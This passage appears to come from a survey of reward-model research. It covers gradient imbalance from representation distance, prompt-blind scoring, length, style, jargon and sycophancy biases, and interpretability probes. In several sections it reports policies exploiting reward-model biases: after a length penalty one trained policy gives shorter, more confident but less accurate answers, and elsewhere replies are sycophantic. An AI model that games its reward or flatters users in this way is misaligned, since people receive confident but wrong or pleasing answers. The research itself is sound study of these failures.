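The distance between two responses in the hidden state gives availability a concrete form. Write m for the margin and h⁺ and h⁻ for the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. For a scalar head with weights w, the gradient derived earlier then has the length

‖gradient‖ = (1 − σ(m)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, call 1 − σ(m) the prediction error and ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ the representation distance. The formula is exact for the head. For the rest of the network they derive an upper bound. Let J⁺ and J⁻ describe how each hidden state changes with the network's parameters. The gradient on those parameters is (σ(m) − 1)(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀw. If ‖J⁺ − J⁻‖ is at most L times the representation distance, the whole gradient has length at most

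k · (1 − σ(m)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

Suppose the model ranks a pair wrongly, with a margin of −1, and the two hidden states are 1 unit apart. The gradient on the head has length 0.73. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly, with a margin of 1, but whose hidden states are 10 units apart, the gradient has length 2.7. The margins change even more unequally, because a gradient step on the head changes a pair's margin in proportion to the square of the distance between its hidden states. With the same small learning rate, the distant pair's margin grows 37 times as much as the misranked pair's.

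The responses in close pairs often differ only subtly. Two programs may differ in a single faulty line, while a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request look very different. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance of the four categories and also the smallest gradients. They also found that gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error.

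Very long training should correct the imbalance, at least for a linear head on pairs it can separate. Distant pairs reach large margins and then contribute almost no gradient, and the head converges to the max-margin separator, which depends on the hardest pairs. Reward model training normally stops long before the head converges.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where μ is a running average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. The size of the update to the head then depends mainly on the prediction error. Xie and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets and tested them on RewardBench.

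| Base model | Training data | Reasoning accuracy, standard loss → NormBT | Average accuracy, standard loss → NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 72.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 75.2% → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 78.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 80.3% → 81.5% |

The gains were largest where the theory predicts, and most of the extra correct rankings came from close pairs. The Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback also improved from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2, and from large sets of candidates it picked responses that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored higher.

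Still, part of the improvement may come simply from limiting very large updates. Gradient clipping, which does only that, raised that model's reasoning accuracy to 78.0%, nearly half of NormBT's gain. The overall scale of the updates matters too, since NormBT without the running average reached only 65.0%, much worse than the standard loss. The correction also didn't help with Chat Hard, the category of trick questions and subtly different answers. Accuracy there changed by less than 0.6 points in all four settings, and both models trained on Unified-Feedback stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Balancing the updates probably does little when a cue in the training data favours the wrong answer. The experiments also cover only small base models.

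The result refines the view that reward models represent only the contrasts in their data. What a reward model learns depends on how far apart the paired responses are, as well as on which features differ between them. The base model sets these distances at the start of training, so it influences which comparisons count most, even when the labels are the same.

### When the prompt goes unused

Reward terms that depend only on the prompt cancel when the two responses' rewards are subtracted, so the prompt can affect a comparison only through terms that also depend on the response, such as whether it answers the question.

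Training may do little to make a reward model learn that interaction. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the chosen response is "Paris" and the rejected one is "Rome". A score that favours "Paris" under every prompt fits the label. It fails only if another pair contains the same two responses to a question about Italy. A score that ignores the prompt then has the same margin between "Paris" and "Rome" in both pairs, and its average loss is lowest when that margin is zero, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each pair. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that such repeats are rare, because there are so many possible responses that different prompts typically come with different pairs. The loss can therefore fall even if the model ignores the prompts entirely.

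In a test of one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, the margins stayed centred on their original values when the prompts in its training data were replaced with other prompts from the same data. This was measured by splitting each margin into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the number c for which σ(margin − c) averages 0.5 over the prompts that could have produced the two responses. If the margins under three equally likely prompts are 3, 1 and −1, then c is 1, and the prompt-related part under the first prompt is 2.

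Mao and colleagues then built a dataset that no prompt-blind score could fit. They took comparisons from SHP and added copies with the labels reversed. In each copy, the prompt also asked for a response as short or as long as possible, whichever justified the reversed label. A reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% after training on the original comparisons alone. Its prompt-free margins favoured the responses that had originally lost. The model had learned much of the reversed preference as a general one instead of one that depended on the added instruction.

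Prioritizing pairs with small prompt-free margins brought accuracy back to 51.6%. The same method raised accuracy from 72% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300,000 ordinary comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a separately trained prompt decoder for the same purpose. These gains suggest that standard training leaves usable information about the prompt unused.

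The best-known result on missing prompts is about math problems. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model pick the best, then altered the reward model's input. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four benchmarks, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a Skywork reward model and for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a Llama-based reward model.

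| Input to the reward model | Qwen, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question, first half of solution removed | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question, second half of solution removed | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |

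Removing the question also changed the Skywork model's scores less than the other edits did. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the scores considerably, as did removing steps from the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution on whether it is coherent rather than on whether it solves the problem.

The Llama results support this less well. Selection improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 without it. Removing half of the solution reduced the gain by about as much. Supplying the wrong question eliminated the gain, so the reward model evidently checks the solution against the question when there is one.

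Leaving out the question may also matter little because a mathematical solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states what it is calculating. All the candidates also attempt the same problem, so the reward model seldom has to reject a good solution to a different one. Adding such solutions would test more directly whether it understands the question. The study is also weak evidence about pairwise training, since Xu and colleagues focus on reward models that learn from labels for whether a solution or step is correct. The cancellation of the prompt in pairwise training cannot explain how those models behave.

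Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found strong sensitivity to the prompt in reward models that do learn from pairs. They scored each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. In three such models, the right prompt produced the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.6 standard deviations on average.

This is compatible with the stable margins that Mao and colleagues observed. If a wrong prompt lowers the scores of both responses by 3, the margin between them does not change. It also isn't clear that the margin should change, because both responses are usually irrelevant to a random prompt. A stricter test would use prompts that keep both responses relevant but change which one is better, as in the Paris and Rome example.

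The sensitivity to wrong prompts is harder to explain from the comparisons alone. Both responses in an ordinary pair usually address the prompt, so the model learns little from the pair about how to score a response that does not. Yet when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bradley–Terry loss on only 6,667 pairs, wrong prompts lowered its scores by about 2 standard deviations. This sensitivity most likely comes from the base model, which had already learned from pretraining which texts tend to follow which prompts.

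## Length and style biases as evidence

Length and formatting are easy cues that often differ between the two responses in a pair. The three answers predict different things about them. If the contrast answer is right, a bias toward a feature should track how often the response with more of that feature is chosen in the training pairs. If the recovery answer is right, the bias should shrink to the labellers' actual preference for the feature as developers add pairs in which the response with more of the feature has less of the target value. If the pretraining answer is right, reward models trained on the same pairs should have different biases when their base models differ.

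### The early length results

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical question sites. In RLCD, a synthetic dataset, a language model writes the two responses under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

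| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-only shift does not affect them. On WebGPT, training the policy on the learned reward lengthened its average response from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length. A policy trained on a reward based only on length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. Language models simulated the human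 judges in these comparisons and may themselves favour long answers.

WebGPT has the smallest skew towards long responses but the highest correlation between length and score. This can be consistent with the contrast answer, because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not the size of the effect. A score that depended only on which response was longer would fit the WebGPT labels best with a margin of log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23. That margin is small, but length would still account for all of the variation. The WebGPT model had apparently learned little besides length, since its accuracy fell almost to chance after balancing.

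The researchers balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, by similar amounts. The correlation between length and reward then disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, as the contrast answer predicts, but hardly changed on RLCD. Perhaps the chosen responses in RLCD contained more detail for their length. A reward model that learned to reward detail would still give long responses higher scores, because more detailed responses tend to be longer.

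### When length is part of quality

This possibility is the main objection to treating length as a bias. Longer answers often contain more information, and a good reward model should reward that information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which scores rose with length when the extra words were informative, and in which the relationship flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens.

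A claim that a reward model is biased towards length can mean three things:

- *Correlation with the score*: longer responses tend to score higher.
- *Causal effect on the score*: lengthening a response while changing nothing else raises its score.
- *Departure from what annotators want*: lengthening a response affects its score differently from how it affects people's choices.

Singhal and colleagues' figures are mostly correlations. Even if length itself raises the reward, that isn't a flaw when people want the longer version. If the reward model weighs length differently from the annotators, it has failed to recover their preferences. Agreement with the annotators wouldn't show that it represents the target value, because they may also mistake padding for quality.

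Correlations between a response's features and its reward are a poor guide to what causes the reward. In *REWARDEXPLAINER*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The addition raised the score and the removal lowered it for only 35% to 38% of the explanations, depending on the reward model. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* applies the same logic to length, using pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with similar lengths but different content.

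### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured causal effects and departures together for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote the result to have less of it. The test compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer, so that the feature is not confused with other traces of rewriting, which both rewrites should contain.

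Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what the study was testing. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, were built on Gemma or Llama base models, and were all trained on the same Skywork dataset.

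The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague version higher in about 61%, again far more often than people did. The length result is hard to explain as a preference for more information, because the instruction for producing the longer version was to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

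Structure had the largest causal effect but caused little disagreement between reward models and people. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges were much more biased towards flattery, choosing that version about 75% to 85% of the time when people chose it about half the time.

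The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than 50% for jargon. If they had picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people on about 49%. Their scores were therefore not useful for predicting where people would accept jargon.

The figures for individual pairs are less reliable for length and sycophancy. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with 57% for vagueness. Three people choosing at random between two responses would agree 25% of the time, though these judges could also call a tie. Much of the disagreement between the model and the human majority on length and sycophancy pairs could therefore be noise in the majority's choices. The overall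 rates are more reliable, because noise alone would push the human preference for longer answers towards 50%, not down to 33.7%.

### Whether the biases follow the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%.

The preference for structure is 65.5% in the training data and 89.5% in the reward model, but this difference doesn't show that training amplified the preference, because the two percentages measure different things. A reward model that matched the training data exactly would give structured responses an average margin of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. When two test responses differ only in structure, any positive margin, however small, makes the structured one win, so a perfectly calibrated model could prefer it in 100% of such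 pairs.

The paper's correlations need the same caution, because counting wins inflates their size. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choice averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Counting wins should not reverse a correlation's sign, so the difference in sign is stronger evidence than the difference in size.

The results for structure and jargon fit the view that reward models represent only the contrasts in their data. Structured responses were preferred in the training pairs, and the reward models favoured them too. Jargon had almost no effect on either the training preferences or the reward models' scores, although the new human judges disliked it. The results for length and vagueness do not fit this view. Both features correlated with the training labels about as much as with the new human judgements, and the new judges mostly preferred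 the shorter version. The reward models favoured length even though the training pairs gave no obvious reason to do so.

The preference for length could have come from the base models or, less directly, from the pairs. If long rejected responses often lost because they were off topic, a model that accounts for relevance may still learn a positive weight on length, even though length and preference are unrelated or negatively related overall. The results are averages over the four reward models, so they can't separate these explanations.

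Five features in one dataset are weak evidence about where biases come from. Retraining supports the idea that the training pairs help cause these biases. Adding rejected responses with an unwanted feature lowered the reward models' preference for all five features, although the drops for structure and sycophancy were within sampling error.

### Length and style in newer reward models

Length and score are much less correlated in recent reward models. Lamparth and colleagues computed the correlation within sets of 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. For four recent models, it was between −0.06 and 0.13, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the responses came from a different language model, but the drop is large.

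Of the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the one released with RewardBench 2 had a correlation of −0.06 and the Skywork model had one of 0.13. The other two, both Skywork models built on Qwen, had correlations of 0.07 and 0.09. So the training recipe seems to have mattered more than the base model, though all four correlations were within 0.03 of zero on grade-school mathematics problems.

The improvement does not mean that these models have learned the target value. Some recent reward models have a reversed length bias, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to developers curating the lengths of responses in the training data. These models are less likely to score a long correct solution above a short wrong one. If the curated pairs had taught them to score only correctness, length would not affect their scores.

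RM-Bench varies style and correctness separately. A Skywork model that averaged 70.1% on the benchmark scored 89.0% when the correct response had the more favourable style, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when the wrong response had the more favourable style. Its accuracy with matched styles shows that its scores contain information about correctness, but changing only the style moved its accuracy by 42 points.

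Newer measurements are similar. In *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five reward models averaged 52.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, with a range from 44.6% to 60.0%. The same models scored between 20.3% and 50.7% on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes that went against the more favourable style.

The second set of results exaggerates the problem. If style sways most voters, a reward model that predicts the usual vote will be wrong on pairs selected because the vote went the other way. RM-Bench avoids this because its correct responses don't depend on a vote.

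### What happens when developers correct one bias

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score of responses at each length and subtracts it, which requires no retraining. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit the relationship between length and the biased part of the reward, instead of assuming it is linear. Corrections like these risk removing the part of the score that rightly depends on length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) studied this risk for two other methods, length balancing and a reward model with a separate output for length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

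A correction can also appear to work and still leave the bias in place. Lamparth and colleagues applied *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses from all prompts. But the correlation within individual prompts became stronger for most of the models.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before → after | GSM8K mathematics, before → after |
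|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 |

The prompt-only shift may explain the discrepancy. Suppose essay prompts get long responses that score around 5, and factual questions get short responses that score around 1. Longer responses then score higher in the pooled data even if length has no effect on the score within either kind of prompt. Subtracting the pooled trend would wrongly penalise the longer of two essays. In mathematics, hard problems have long solutions and low scores, so the trend could run the other way and the correction would favour long solutions.

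The correction had mixed effects on the selected responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the corrected models' picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected models' picks. On GSM8K, the correction lowered the accuracy of the RewardBench 2 model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than a percentage point. A correction that edits activations did better, winning more than half of the AlpacaEval comparisons for four of the five models.

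Lamparth and colleagues also tested how a length correction affects a policy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from the score, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed at about 61%. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their values before training.

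The paper calls this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from the score leads the policy to exploit another. In a simple case from its proofs, the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1, and only quality matters. Let ρ be the correlation between length and quality among the starting policy's responses, which follow a normal distribution, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Removing length from the score changes the trained policy's average quality by −ρ/β. With β = 1, average quality falls by 0.5 if ρ is 0.5 and rises by 0.5 if ρ is −0.5. The same formula gives the change in average confidence, with ρ as the correlation between length and confidence. If shorter responses tend to be more confident, because hedging takes words, removing length from the score makes the policy more confident.

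These correlations depend on the policy's responses, so a fixed set of test pairs may not reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and a harmful overcorrection can all give the same results on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true value of every response. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

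The training experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in this setting. The penalty may have made the policy worse at recalling facts, although the steady MMLU results are evidence against general damage to the policy. The study also covers only one policy and one reward model.

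Sycophantic replies can also be shorter. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but there was no clear change in sycophancy in the training experiment.

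### The same cues in test pairs

Benchmarks can hide these biases if their pairs contain the same cues as the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. They ran this search on RewardBench 2, where random guessing picks the best response about a quarter of the time.

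In the factuality subset, 47% of the responses with markdown section headers were chosen. In the mathematics subset, 50% of the responses containing "step by step" were chosen, compared with 86% of those that offered to help solve the problem step by step. In the safety subset, 78% of the responses that opened with an apology or refusal were chosen. The search tested 95 patterns in the subset on following precise instructions and found nothing.

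Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so their results show which shortcuts would work but not whether reward models use them. Some of the patterns are also not spurious. Refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, and a reward model should score such a refusal highly. A bias towards long responses would also lower a reward model's accuracy in the subsets on staying focused and on questions with several correct answers, where longer responses were more likely to be rejected.

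A cue learned in training raises a reward model's benchmark score if it also predicts the correct answers in the benchmark, and lowers the score if it predicts the wrong ones. LMArena's voters, for example, favoured markdown formatting and disliked refusals. A reward model that learned both preferences could gain accuracy on factuality questions without checking any facts. It would lose accuracy on safety questions, as did the model that Movva and colleagues trained on those votes.

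## What probes and feature analyses find inside reward models

Benchmarks show which response a reward model scores higher, but not which property of the response produced the score. Researchers examine the model's hidden states to identify that property and to test whether the model represents the target value.

### What a probe and an intervention can prove

The simplest probe is a difference of means. A researcher collects responses that have some property and responses that lack it, averages the hidden states of each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p, and p·h measures how strongly a hidden state h shows the property. If p·h separates the two groups on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the property, but the reward model's score may not depend on it.

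To test whether the score depends on the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the hidden state h. Null-space projection replaces h with h − (p·h)p, which removes everything along the probe direction p. With a scalar head w, this subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. Suppose p measures verbosity, p·h is 4 for a long response and 1 for a short one, and w·p is −0.5. Verbosity then lowers the long response's score by 1.5 points relative to the short one's, and the projection removes that penalty. If w·p were zero, the projection would not change any score, even though the probe could separate long from short responses perfectly.

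Activation patching tests individual parts of the network. With *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, the user copies one component's output from the rejected response into the model's processing of the chosen response and measures how much of the margin disappears. Such edits can put the network into states that no real text would produce, so the change in score may exaggerate or hide what the component normally does.

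Neither method shows that the feature is the target value, because both depend on the examples that define the property. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), which probed policies instead of reward models, argues that only the intended feature should fit all the labels in a large and varied set of contrasting examples. Developers make the same assumption about preference pairs, and it can fail in the same way. If correct answers in the probe's examples also sound more confident, a "correctness" direction may partly measure confidence. Whether or not it does, removing it could lower the reward model's accuracy on similar examples.

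This problem is worse when the probe is built from the reward model's own training pairs. If a scalar head starts at zero, its first gradient step, averaged over all pairs, points along the mean hidden state of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, which is the same direction a difference-of-means probe uses. So finding that the score depends on this direction would mostly confirm that the model had been trained.

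A feature can also causally affect a reward model's scores and still seem like a poor part of the target value. The early project *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked for the features that most affected the scores of a 7-billion-parameter preference model. A commenter on the post accepted that manipulating the features worked but found them very superficial, with a penalty for web addresses as one example.

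### Five biases in five reward models

In the broadest study of this kind, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined the same five reward models on which Lamparth and colleagues later compared length corrections. For each bias, they wrote pairs of answers that differed in the relevant property, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They ran both answers through the reward model, took the hidden state at the last token, just before the head, and subtracted the mean for one kind of answer from the mean for the other to get a direction for the bias. They then projected this direction out of the hidden states for new answers and scored those answers again, which does not require retraining the reward model. Where a bias needed several directions, they first made them perpendicular to one another.

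The length-bias test used grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a rewrite of the correct one that was almost three times as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The hedging test measured how much accuracy fell when only the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The sycophancy test added a wrong answer suggested by the user and measured how often the reward model endorsed that answer on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. Arrows in the table show the effect of the projection.

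| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution | Prefers long correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Endorses wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 23.7% |
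| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43.1% |

The four newer models penalise long solutions, and the projection removes most of the penalty in three of them without affecting accuracy on short solutions. These models evidently contain information about correctness that the length penalty was partly overriding. The DeBERTa model does not, since its 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from preferring long text, and it does no better than guessing once the projection removes that preference.

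The projection for hedging also revealed some sensitivity to correctness. On MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it had ranked that answer first. After the projection, it scored the direct version higher 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first and 33.7% of the time when it had not. Fein and colleagues interpret this difference as reflecting the model's real uncertainty. Selection may account for part of it, though, because the correct answer ranks first when its direct version happens to score highly, and a high score also makes that version more likely to beat the hedged one.

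Another experiment shows that a direction can carry both bias and useful information. It added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and tested whether the reward model gave higher rewards to more confident statements on questions it could answer. Removing the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the one built on Llama. Removing half of the component left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged. The drop after full removal suggests that the direction carried useful information in that model.

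All five models also had a position bias, meaning that the score of a correct answer depended on its position in a list of options. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first. On mathematics questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions, which the projection reduced to 4.3. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.7 after the projection.

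### Biases that resist a linear correction

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because removing one or a few directions reduces them. They classify sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models as high-complexity.

For sycophancy, the projection made reward models less receptive to both wrong and correct suggestions. On BigBench questions, the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B endorsed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the projection, down from 36.5%. On questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On mathematics questions, however, the projection made the RewardBench 2 model endorse wrong suggestions more often and accept correct ones less often.

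"High complexity" may be a misleading name for this, because the internal feature could be as simple as agreement with the user. The target value depends on whether the user is right, and removing the agreement feature cannot add that judgement to the reward model.

To measure style preferences, the team scored how closely each response resembled the writing of each of ten language models in particular. The score was the response's probability under that model, per byte of text, minus the median for the other nine. Across 4,800 responses, the correlation between this score and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

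These correlations suggest that style preferences come more from the preference data than from the base model. The Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B share a training pipeline, and their style preferences are nearly the same. The Llama-based model's rewards have a correlation of 0.19 with Llama 3.1's style and 0.08 with Qwen3 8B's, while the Qwen-based model's have correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Neither seems to give extra reward to its own base model's style. The older DeBERTa model, trained on different data, rewards the style of the Llama 2 chat models, which all three Skywork models penalise. However, the correlations pool responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary reward offsets between prompts may distort them.

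To check the split between the two groups, the team trained a classifier to separate each pair of classes, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier. If a single direction encodes the property, the second classifier should do little better than guessing. For hedging, the AUC fell from between 0.81 and 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.56. The results for length were similar in the larger models, but in the smallest Skywork model the AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.77, so this model must encode length in several directions.

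This check supports the split less well for the other biases. For style, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, similar to the result for position, a supposedly simpler bias. Unlike the sycophancy probe, the sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with correct claims from agreement with wrong ones, and it mostly did poorly, scoring 0.49–0.77. This doesn't show that the information is missing, because the classifier needs one boundary for all questions, whereas a reward model only has to order the answers to the same question.

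### Whether the corrections hold up elsewhere

The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any projection. It stayed at 70.1% after the hedging projection and fell to 69.3% after the length projection, the position projection, or all three together. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points. However, the formal test only ruled out a loss of more than 5 points, which is about the whole spread among the benchmark's five leading models.

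Directions learned on narrow data also affected scores on new data. On RewardBench 2, the length projection learned from mathematics solutions reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer models, which had been penalising length, it left the correlation unchanged or raised it slightly. The hedging projection reversed the reward models' choice in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

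When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the length projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other models changed by no more than 0.2 points. Removing a bias from a good reward model may therefore matter little when the candidates do not differ much in the biased feature.

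### Features that raise or lower the score

A probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought to test. Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone choosing properties in advance. Movva and colleagues used them on embeddings of preference data, and the same method can also break a reward model's own hidden states into thousands of features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. They trained it on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it read about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a new head on 80,000 Skywork pairs. The score is

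r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ(x, y),

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight. Only a small fraction of the features are active for any response, so one can list exactly which features produced a score.

GPT-4o named the features based on the RM-Bench texts that activated them. RM-Bench is separate from the training pairs, so the names are not circular. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to what GPT-4o called ethical considerations. Features for insults and for harmful advice have negative weights.

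Some of the examples don't fully support the feature names. The texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature include both a warning about sharing sensitive information and a stock closing line inviting further questions, so the feature may partly detect the tone of a polite assistant. Calculation and programming are kinds of content, and a wrong calculation could presumably activate that feature as well as a right one.

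The researchers then picked the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RM-Bench's safety pairs and changed its weight. On RewardBench 2, the scores of safe responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. Because the score is a weighted sum, some rise was inevitable, so the informative result is that the effect was selective. But the comparison group mixes unsafe responses with responses to every other kind of prompt, so a change in the unsafe responses' scores could have been missed.

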